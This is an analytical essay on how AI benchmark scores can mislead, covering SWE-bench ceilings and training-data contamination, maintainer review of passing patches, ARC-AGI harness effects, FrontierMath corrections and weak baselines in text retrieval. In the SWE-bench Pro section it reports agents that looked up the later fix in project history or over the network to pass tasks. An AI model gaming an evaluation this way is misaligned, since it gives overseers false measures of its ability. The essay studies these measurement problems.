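An analyst who cannot check the problems can try to estimate the ceiling by fitting *c* in the logistic curve to the scores. The table below shows why this is risky. It lists the later scores projected under two ceilings from two Claude scores, from October 2024 and February 2025, if ability kept growing at the same rate.

| Date | Model | Actual score | Projected, ceiling 83.6% | Projected, ceiling 100% |
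|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 49.0% | starting point | starting point |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | starting point | starting point |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 82.1% | 93.5% |

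In May 2025 the two projections were 2 points apart, about one standard error, so nobody could tell from the scores which ceiling was right. By February 2026 they were 10 points apart, and the actual score was within a point of the lower one. Fitting *c* then would have given a ceiling close to the one implied by OpenAI's audit, which used an unrelated method, and I think most analysts would have investigated no further.

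Two months later Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. The near-perfect match with the 100% projection is partly luck, because a line through two points is unreliable and Anthropic changed its harness between them. But the jump rules out a fixed ceiling of 83.6%. Early in a series, *c* is poorly determined because the curve has not bent yet. Even a later bend can prove temporary, as this one did.

### Scores above the ceiling

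At 93.9%, a model fails about 30 problems in each run. Even if all these failures were among the 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers faulted, the model would still pass at least 51 of the 82. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports 95.5% for Mythos 5 in June, above even the 95% ceiling implied by the lowest estimate of faulty problems.

Models can evidently pass many faulty problems. If *f* is the share of faulty problems and *q* is the share of these that the best models pass anyway, the ceiling becomes

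$$c = 1 - f(1-q)$$

With *f* at 16.4%, the ceiling is 83.6% if *q* is zero and 95.5% if *q* is 73%. The ceiling can therefore rise while the problems stay the same, and what the rise means depends on how models pass the faulty ones. Some of the rise may reflect skill, since a model that follows a project's naming habits closely may come up with `get_annotation` by itself, and OpenAI concedes that some might. Models may also pass because the answers were in their training data.

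This was OpenAI's second objection to the benchmark. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it, which are both in Django's release notes.

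OpenAI then looked for contamination in models from three companies. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the original fix, and used it to prompt each model for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment in the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem and its fix when given only the problem's identifier. All three had almost certainly trained on some of the material, which is unsurprising because the projects are public and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

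It is much less clear how many points memorization added to scores. OpenAI published striking examples but did not estimate the effect. It concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software ability, which goes further than its evidence. Anthropic attempted an estimate for Mythos Preview. It used a Claude model to compare every solution with the original fix and rate the probability of memorization, then removed any problem on which any of the compared models was suspected of it. At the company's reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench tests, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified the lead had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained.

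That is decent evidence that most of the jump was real, though Anthropic was checking its own model. The method checks for copied code and comments, so it could miss a model that had learned only the name of a required function, which can be enough to pass a narrow test.

Training exposure can distort a trend as well as a single score. If *q* rose from 20% to 60% because newer training data covered the projects more thoroughly, the score would rise 6.6 points with no improvement on the sound problems. That is slightly more than the best score gained between August 2025 and February 2026.

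### The same trouble on SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. It withdrew that recommendation within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months (Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*, 2026, dates the article to 8 July). OpenAI's automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

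Subtracting 30% gives a ceiling of 70%, which models had already exceeded, partly because some faults make tasks easier. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. Leaving those tasks out gives a ceiling of about 75%, which is still below the top scores.

Agents could also look up the answers. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents that searched a project's stored history for the later fix or fetched it over the network. CAIS hid the history and blocked the relevant sites. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions this way.

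Pro scores have since flattened. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% in April 2026 and Mythos 5 scored 80.3% in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports 81.2% for that model and no longer lists SWE-bench Verified. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the Pro score rose by about one point, while the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer test of command-line work, rose from 42% to 56%. Given that larger gain, Pro scores more likely flattened because of the test itself than because general coding ability plateaued.

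OpenAI now recommends no particular replacement. It asks for new benchmarks that experienced software developers build specifically to test models, instead of tasks taken from project histories. This should reduce contamination, but it won't guarantee fair tests. DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, used new tasks, yet Anthropic reports that the hidden tests often fit a single reference solution and failed some Fable 5.1 solutions that were equally valid or more rigorous. Anthropic has an obvious interest in explaining its model's failures this way, but SWE-bench's tests had the same problem.

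### Passing the tests with code that maintainers reject

Tests can also pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of three of the twelve projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, covering 95 of the 500 problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch, without being told who had written it.

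Such decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, counting every patch that failed the automated tests as rejected. The adjusted rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

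The reasons ranged from poor style to failure to fix the bug. Only some of them reveal faults in the tests, which were not designed to judge style. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review, so better prompting or feedback might close much of the gap. An earlier, smaller METR study (2025) of 18 tasks also found code that worked but was not ready to use.

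The study is also relevant to OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch wrongly rejected on only one problem. The sample was small and not random, but if unfair tests were the main reason for failures, the maintainers should have found several more such problems. A model's patch can be wrong even when a problem's tests are unfair, so counting faulty problems probably overstates how many points models lose because of them.

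The gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions may be growing, which would matter for measuring trends. METR estimates that the rate at which maintainers accepted patches rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time, and it reverses in one of the three projects. METR calls this weak evidence that the gap is growing, which seems right.

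From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the number that maintainers accepted barely increased, because many of the newly passing patches were poorly written. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, passes rose only from 60 to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality. A detector that used only the test scores would have recorded a clear gain in the first step and almost none in the second.

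## Flat stretches that ended: 3,765 benchmarks and ARC-AGI

The flat stretch on SWE-bench Verified ended after five months. Whether that is typical depends on how often flat stretches end on other benchmarks. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) has the largest collection of benchmark scores over time, covering 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from 2008 to mid-2021. The data came from Papers With Code, a public repository of benchmark results.

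Only 51% of these benchmarks had results from three or more different dates, so many had too little data to show a trend. To compare the shapes of the running-best curves, the researchers required at least five records spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. (A benchmark can have several curves if it uses several performance measures.) A clustering algorithm then sorted the curves into three groups.

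| Shape of the running best | Curves | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet |
| Early rise, then a long halt | 378 | 35% | UCF101 |
| Long halt, then a burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS |

Ott and colleagues call any long halt "saturation/stagnation", so their "stagnation" means a plateau, not a tie among the top systems. Of the 619 curves in the last two groups, 241 (39%) had halts that ended in a burst by the end of the data. This share may be an underestimate, since some of the other halts could have ended after 2021. Curves classed as continuous growth can also slow down later. ImageNet is the paper's example of continuous growth, and its top score rose by only 0.1 points in 2022.

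It is hard to tell from a curve's shape why it went flat. The researchers rescaled every curve so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1. A curve that rose from 20% to 40% and stopped therefore looks the same as one that rose from 60% to 98% and stopped. The clustering also doesn't distinguish between the three possible causes they list for a halt: technology stopped improving, researchers lost interest in the benchmark, or scores reached the ceiling.

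Some halts may also be gaps in the data, because each record score that Papers With Code missed makes a flat stretch look longer than it was. To estimate how many it missed, the researchers read 365 papers that cited a sample of 20 benchmark datasets. Fourteen reported a score that was a record at the time, which implies about 291 such papers in total. Papers With Code had 95 of them, or about a third, but this estimate rests on only 14 papers, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 20% to 54%.

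### Why records become rarer

A running best rises only when a system sets a record, so it has flat stretches even with complete data. Suppose researchers test one system after another and all are equally good, so that only luck separates their scores. *Extremes and Records* (2019) gives the standard argument that any of the first *n* scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the *n*th system sets a record with probability 1/*n*. *Record statistics of integrated random walks and the random acceleration process* (2021) points out that this holds for any continuous distribution of scores. Real benchmark scores can tie, which makes records slightly rarer.

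The expected number of records after *n* systems is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58$$

which is 5.2 for 100 systems and only 7.5 for 1,000. The chance that the next *m* systems set no record, after *N* systems have already been tested, is *N*/(*N* + *m*). The table applies both formulas to a benchmark on which researchers test two equally good systems a month.

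| Year | Expected records | Chance of no record all year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 80% |

A detector that reports a plateau after 12 months without a record has a more than 99% chance of raising an alarm on this series within five years. The alarm would correctly indicate that the systems are not improving, but it would wrongly suggest that progress had stopped at some date. There was no progress at any point, even in the first year, with its three or four records.

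The length of a flat stretch is a poor guide to whether it will last. *Records in a changing world* shows that when a new record is set, the previous one is equally likely to have been set at any earlier point in the series. If the hundredth system sets a record, the flat stretch before it covers on average about half the benchmark's history. *On the Role of Global Warming on the Statistics of Record-Breaking Temperatures* derives how long the initial record lasts in a series where nothing changes. The next observation has an even chance of breaking it, but the average wait is infinite because a few initial records last extremely long.

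Real systems improve, so they keep setting records, but a rule that declares a plateau after 12 months without one is still unreliable. Suppose the average system improves by 3 points a year, and scores of systems tested around the same time are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. With two new systems a month, about a quarter of all 12-month periods would pass without a record, and the rule would more likely than not raise a false alarm within five years.

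Waning interest makes this worse. If researchers tested only four systems a year in the same example, about a third of 12-month periods would have no record. If they stopped testing, the line would stay flat. Attention was very uneven across the benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' collection. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78%. A flat line on an obscure benchmark is therefore weak evidence about technological progress. An analyst can at least check how many systems people tested during the flat stretch, and whether any came from a leading developer.

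Luck probably explains few of the 1,079 rises, however. If all systems were equally good, the expected number of records would reach five only after 83 tests, and a sample of the more popular 2018 datasets had a median of 14 papers each. The five-record filter excludes benchmarks that produced two or three records and then no more, so the 35% share of halted curves doesn't include them.

### ARC-AGI: two versions of a puzzle test

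Progress on ARC-AGI was slow for a long time, then sped up abruptly. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the benchmark in 2019 as a set of abstract puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People solve a typical puzzle in about 30 seconds.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Programs of this kind dominated for the next three years. The best score was still only 33% when a new competition began in 2024, and it was 55.5% by the end, as *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before they answer, also began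 to do well on the puzzles.

By early 2024, this chart showed a gain of 13 points in about four years, while language models went from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, argues that the slow line was accurate because language models without reasoning could only recall and recombine patterns from their training data. It says even the latest such models still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. If so, it would have been a mistake to treat the line as a measure of AI progress in general.

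The competition also grew, from $20,000 in prizes and 913 teams in 2020, to $100,000 in prizes in both 2022 and 2023, to over $1 million and 1,430 teams in 2024. Part of the jump in 2024 may therefore reflect extra effort, but the winning methods were also new. The best competitors used test-time training, which adjusts a model on each puzzle's own examples before it answers. The earlier competitions had produced nothing comparable.

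In March 2025 the foundation released version 2, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists scores on both versions as of May 2025.

| System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber (2020 competition) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| o1-pro (low) | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
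| ARChitects (2024 competition) | 56.0% | 2.5% |

The systems in the first and last rows are about four years apart. Their scores differ by 39 points on version 1 but by less than one point on version 2. According to the paper, version 2 scores below 5% should not be treated as meaningful, because they may come from lucky pattern matches. If version 2 had been the only version, and older systems had been tested on it, scores would have looked flat from 2020 to 2025.

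Scores then rose quickly. The winner of the 2025 competition reached 24% with a small model of 4 billion parameters. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition, whose system had to run offline, scored 91.25%.

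### Steady growth below the floor

A burst like this can happen even when ability rises steadily, because the logistic curve from the first section is as flat at the bottom as at the top. Suppose a test has 120 puzzles, a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, and the best model's ability *x* starts far below the test's difficulty and rises by 1 every year.

| Year | Ability *x* | Score | Puzzles solved |
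|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.3 |
| 1 | −5 | 0.7% | 0.8 |
| 2 | −4 | 1.8% | 2.2 |
| 3 | −3 | 4.7% | 5.7 |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 14 |
| 5 | −1 | 27% | 32 |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 60 |
| 7 | 1 | 73% | 88 |

Ability grows as much between years 1 and 2 as between years 5 and 6. But the year-2 model would solve only about one more puzzle on average than the year-1 model, and nearly a third of the time it would solve no more. A detector would wrongly report a plateau for the first few years and then a sudden acceleration. Some of the 241 curves with a halt and a burst may have arisen this way.

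When a puzzle is far too hard for two models, running it more times helps only a little in telling which is better, and an easier test helps much more. In May 2025, ARC-AGI-1 could still rank systems that ARC-AGI-2 could not. This is one reason to combine many benchmarks of different difficulty into a single index.

None of this proves that ability on version 2 grew steadily. The same scores would result if ability had stayed flat until 2025 and then jumped. Scores on version 1 did jump in 2024, which suggests that growth was uneven.

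### Version 3: from under 1% to 81% in nine months

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and must find out by trial and error what its actions do and what counts as winning. At least two out of ten ordinary people had fully solved each game in the test. The best AI model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

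The scoring rule is partly responsible for such low numbers. It compares the agent's actions on each level with those of a fairly efficient human, and squares the ratio:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}\right)^2$$

The rule also caps the ratio and gives later levels more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score and the last 5/15. An agent that finishes only the first level of every game, with three times as many actions as the human, scores 1/9 × 1/15, or 0.7%. An agent that finishes every level of every game with four times as many actions scores 6.25%. These two agents differ greatly in ability, but both would appear near the bottom of a chart from 0% to 100%.

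The foundation squared the ratio to separate agents that are nearly as efficient as people from those that are merely competent. This makes the test more sensitive to differences among efficient agents and less sensitive to differences among inefficient ones. An agent that goes from four times the human number of actions to twice the human number gains 19 points, while one that goes from twice the human number to matching it gains 75.

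ARC-AGI-3 scores hardly moved for two months. In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were both below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November. The best score on the standard setup is now 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

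The harness accounts for much of the remaining gap to 100%, and for some of the early flatness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Scores also varied with reasoning effort. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. A chart could therefore show the same model at 38.6% or 99.9%, depending on the harness and effort level.

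OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect at scores closer to the bottom of the scale. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. The score tripled when the company turned on two settings, one that retains the model's reasoning and one that condenses its history. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

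In an even starker case from the foundation's own tests, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The foundation concludes that such harnesses add human insight about the games and do not generalise, so it keeps those results off its official leaderboard. That policy is sensible for measuring what models can do unaided, but it means that a model with an official score near zero may need only modest help to score much higher.

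### What the rises measured

The end of a flat stretch needs as much scrutiny as the flat stretch. The foundation believes that developers' models had trained heavily on puzzles like those in versions 1 and 2, on purpose or not. It cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC-AGI's number-to-colour code when given a grid of numbers with no mention of the test. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. A model trained this way could do well on new puzzles without much of the general ability to adapt that Chollet set out to measure.

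The competition results support this suspicion to some extent. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard after training from scratch. That is more than ten times o3's score in May 2025, though the tiny model is clearly not more capable in general. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much larger system, built around an open language model, that scored 87.22% on version 2 and 75.56% on version 3 without internet access. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component.

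Version 3 is better protected because its private games deliberately differ from the 25 public ones, and the foundation scores leading models only on the private games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in those private games. Developers could still have trained on large numbers of invented games, and the foundation cannot inspect their training data. But a model that learned to master unfamiliar games this way has learned something fairly close to what the test is meant to measure, so the rise on version 3 is stronger evidence of real progress than the rise on version 2.

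### FrontierMath Tier 4

Scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath also rose quickly from near zero. A contributor recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that models solved about 2% of the problems when the benchmark appeared, and the feeling was that they would not exceed 5% for years. Within months they were at 10% to 25%. Epoch AI then commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems designed as short research projects, and suggested that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

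When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5% (two or three problems). In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported a new high of 48% (23 of the 48 non-public problems) for a system of agents with no time limit. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and describes the tier as saturated.

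The first two scores predate Epoch's corrections of June 2026, so the third comes from a different test. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that an AI-assisted check in May had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers. If a third of the original Tier 4 problems had answer keys that no correct solution could match, the highest attainable score was about 67%. At the 42% that the full review found, it was about 58%. The system that scored 48% may therefore have been within ten or twenty points of the maximum. If Epoch had not corrected the problems, scores would probably have soon flattened at a level where most readers would have seen plenty of room for improvement.

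The forecasts made when scores were near the floor failed for a different reason. A score of 2% or 5% shows that a model is too weak for a test but gives little indication of how much too weak, so it can't be used to estimate how many years of progress remain. On the logistic curve, going from 5% to 50% takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 95%.

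## Text retrieval, 1998 to 2008: a real plateau behind reported gains

From 1998 to 2008, text retrieval researchers reported dozens of improvements while scores on their shared tests stayed roughly level. They had no leaderboard like those for SWE-bench and ARC-AGI, where anyone can look up the best scores and see when they stop rising.

The task is ad hoc retrieval, in which a system receives a new query and ranks the documents in a fixed collection by relevance. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST runs, builds the test collections. TREC-8, from 1999, has about 525,000 newspaper articles and government documents, 50 search topics, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. The usual score is mean average precision (MAP). For a topic with *R* relevant documents, average precision is

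$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the rank of the *i*-th relevant document in the system's list. A document that the system misses adds zero. If a topic has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. MAP is the average over all topics.

### A decade of papers on one chart

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collects the scores reported on TREC collections at two leading conferences, SIGIR (1998 to 2008) and CIKM (2004 to 2008). *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009), a workshop paper on the same survey, counts 108 papers, 90 of them mainly about retrieval effectiveness. For each paper, Armstrong and colleagues recorded the new system's score and the baseline, which is the score of the system it was meant to improve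 on.

The claimed gains were often statistically significant and sometimes substantial. But when the surveyors charted every paper's scores by year, rather than only the best score to date, neither the baselines nor the new systems showed an upward trend. Baselines were often below the median of the original TREC entries, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic entry. Terrier, a free search engine, scored 0.248 on the TREC 7 collection, better than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

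Armstrong and colleagues concede that the best of many entries owes its score partly to luck, which makes it a hard target. But later researchers had years of new methods and the benefit of hindsight. The survey could also detect progress, since it found that scores kept rising on a 2003 web task called topic distillation.

Scores on different years' collections aren't directly comparable because some topics are harder than others. For *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) therefore ran five public search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine collections from 1994 to 2005. Using these runs as a common reference, they found no overall improvement.

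Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, object that the charts mix short queries with long ones, and that the best TREC entry usually used the longer text. Among short-query results alone, several beat the best short-query TREC entry, and on two collections most did. This is a fair correction. Scores did improve on some collections, though much less than a reader of the individual papers would have expected.

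### How ten gains can leave the best score unchanged

Suppose a well-tuned public search engine already scores 0.300 on a collection. Over the next ten years, ten teams each take a weaker system as their baseline, improve it by 5% and publish the result.

| Year | Baseline | New system | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.280 | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.252 | 0.300 |
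| 4 | 0.280 | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.220 | 0.231 | 0.300 |
| 6 | 0.280 | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| 7 | 0.220 | 0.231 | 0.300 |
| 8 | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.300 |
| 9 | 0.240 | 0.252 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.280 | 0.294 | 0.300 |

The new systems average 0.269 in both the first five years and the last five. If each team had started from the best existing system and gained the same 5%, the tenth team's system would have scored 0.300 × 1.05¹⁰ = 0.489.

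Every gain in the table can pass a significance test. Researchers use a paired test, which compares two systems topic by topic. Suppose there are 50 topics and the difference between the systems has a standard deviation of 0.035 across them. The average difference then has a standard error of 0.035 / √50 = 0.005, so any gain above about 0.010 is significant at the usual 5% level. The smallest gain in the table is 0.011.

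All ten tests may be correct, because each new system beats its own baseline. None of the tests includes the system that scores 0.300, so they can't show that a better system already exists. Testing on more topics would only make the comparison with the weaker baseline more precise. A chart of all ten results makes the lack of progress obvious, because the reader can compare each new system with every earlier one. In practice such charts were hard to draw, because the 108 papers used 83 variants of 11 basic collections.

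*The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) examines a 2018 paper that reported a MAP of 0.2971 for a neural ranking model and 0.2865 for the strongest older method it included, a gain of 3.7%. Lin carefully tuned a similar older method, and it scored 0.2973. It combines BM25, a formula from about 1994 that scores documents by the query words they contain, with RM3, which adds words from the top-ranked documents to the query and searches again. Lin suspects that researchers tune their baselines less rigorously than they should because a better baseline shrinks the gain they can report.

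Weak baselines matter partly because an improvement that helps a weak system often doesn't help a strong one. For example, a new method might find articles about automobiles when the query says "car", but a baseline that expands queries may already find them. Kharazmi and colleagues tested nine ways of making search results more diverse on 71 TREC entries. One method significantly improved 18 of the 19 weakest entries, 25 of the 42 in the middle and only one of the ten strongest. Some of the other methods made strong entries significantly worse.

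### Ten more years, then a rise

The 2009 survey was well known, with over 130 citations by October 2018, but it did not end the practice. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) repeated the survey in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, using a single collection, Robust04, which has 249 topics. They extracted scores from 109 papers published between 2005 and 2018 and again found no obvious upward trend. In 36 papers the baseline was below the median TREC entry from 2004, and in 25 even the best result was below that median. Only six papers beat the best TREC entry. The highest score, 0.3686, came from a 2009 method that merges the rankings of several systems.

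Some of these papers were about speed or other matters, so their authors had no reason to aim for a record. That can't explain the results of the 18 neural papers, 12 of which had a best result below that of RM3 with default settings.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether neural models still improved results when added to a strong baseline. One model, DRMM, had originally raised MAP from 0.255 to 0.279, a gain of 9%, but tuned BM25 with RM3 scored 0.303. When they used DRMM to re-rank the results of BM25 with RM3, MAP rose to 0.315, a gain of 4% that was significant even after correction for multiple tests. Four other neural models gave no significant gain. The original DRMM paper had therefore found a real effect, but its baseline was so weak that the resulting system was no advance.

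Scores on Robust04 then rose with pretrained language models, which learn from large amounts of general text before they learn to rank documents. *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (2020) reports a MAP of 0.384 for a model built on Google's T5. The model learned to rank from a separate large collection of queries, and the researchers used Robust04 only for testing. The table also includes two other pretrained systems, Birch and PARADE, from the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020).

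| Year | System | MAP on Robust04 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Median TREC entry, short queries | 0.258 |
| 2004 | Best TREC entry | 0.333 |
| 2009 | Merged rankings | 0.369 |
| 2016 | DRMM | 0.279 |
| 2019 | Tuned BM25 with RM3 | 0.303 |
| 2019 | DRMM on top of tuned BM25 with RM3 | 0.315 |
| 2019 | Birch | 0.370 |
| 2020 | T5 | 0.384 |
| 2020 | PARADE | 0.408 |

Experimental conditions differ between rows, so small gaps mean little. Birch, for instance, only matched the 2009 record. But the later scores are clearly higher. Lin withdrew his scepticism about neural methods in *The neural hype, justified!*, published in December 2019 in the same newsletter as his earlier complaint.

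### Could the collections still register improvement?

A flat series might also mean that systems had reached the highest scores realistically possible on the tests. Two people judging the same documents often disagree, so a system cannot be expected to match one person's judgements perfectly. In *Ad Hoc IR* (2011), Trotman and Keeler took the documents that a second assessor considered relevant, put them in random order and scored the list against the first assessor's judgements. BM25 often scored about as well as these artificial human rankings, and the two concluded that there was little room for improvement.

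This sets the ceiling too low, because a system can beat a random ordering by putting the documents most likely to be relevant first. On TREC-8, the best automatic entry scored 0.330, while the best entry with human help scored 0.469. An automatic system might not match the higher score, because people had put a lot of effort into the searches they helped with, but scores far above the plateau were clearly possible on this collection.

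The judgements might also be unfair to new methods. TREC's assessors cannot read half a million documents for every topic, so they judge only those that the original entries ranked near the top. Everything else counts as irrelevant. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (*On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, 2020) warned that collections built this way before neural models existed might not evaluate those models fairly. A neural system could find relevant documents that nobody had judged and get no credit for them.

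Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested this question on TREC-8. They ran three neural systems and two older ones, and assessors judged 3,842 previously unjudged documents from these runs and some unused 1999 entries. Only 158 of the documents (4%) were relevant. Adding the new judgements barely changed the order of the 134 systems (rank correlation 0.993, where 1 means an identical order). A neural re-ranker had scored 0.2728 and BM25 with RM3 had scored 0.2750 on the old judgements, and both scored 0.2721 after the new ones were added.

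Missing judgements had therefore hidden almost nothing in this case. However, the neural systems were not tuned for TREC-8, and Voorhees and colleagues acknowledge that another method could still find many unjudged relevant documents, though they think this unlikely. Missing judgements can matter more on other test collections. On *mRobust04* (2022), a version of Robust04 translated into several languages, a neural re-ranker only slightly beat BM25 on the usual score but clearly beat it when unjudged documents did not count against it.

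The rise on Robust04 is the best evidence that the plateau was real. Scores on this collection had been flat for years and rose once better methods arrived, so the collection was able to register improvement. If missing judgements did count against the new models, the true improvement was larger. This evidence concerns published methods that rank documents by their text. Commercial search engines can also learn from users' clicks, which most academic researchers cannot obtain, so web search may have improved throughout the decade without affecting these scores.

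### Weak baselines in graph learning

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) reports a similar survey of models that learn from networks, such as molecules or citation links. A language model extracted 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% gave at least one method a significantly worse score than an earlier paper had reported for it.

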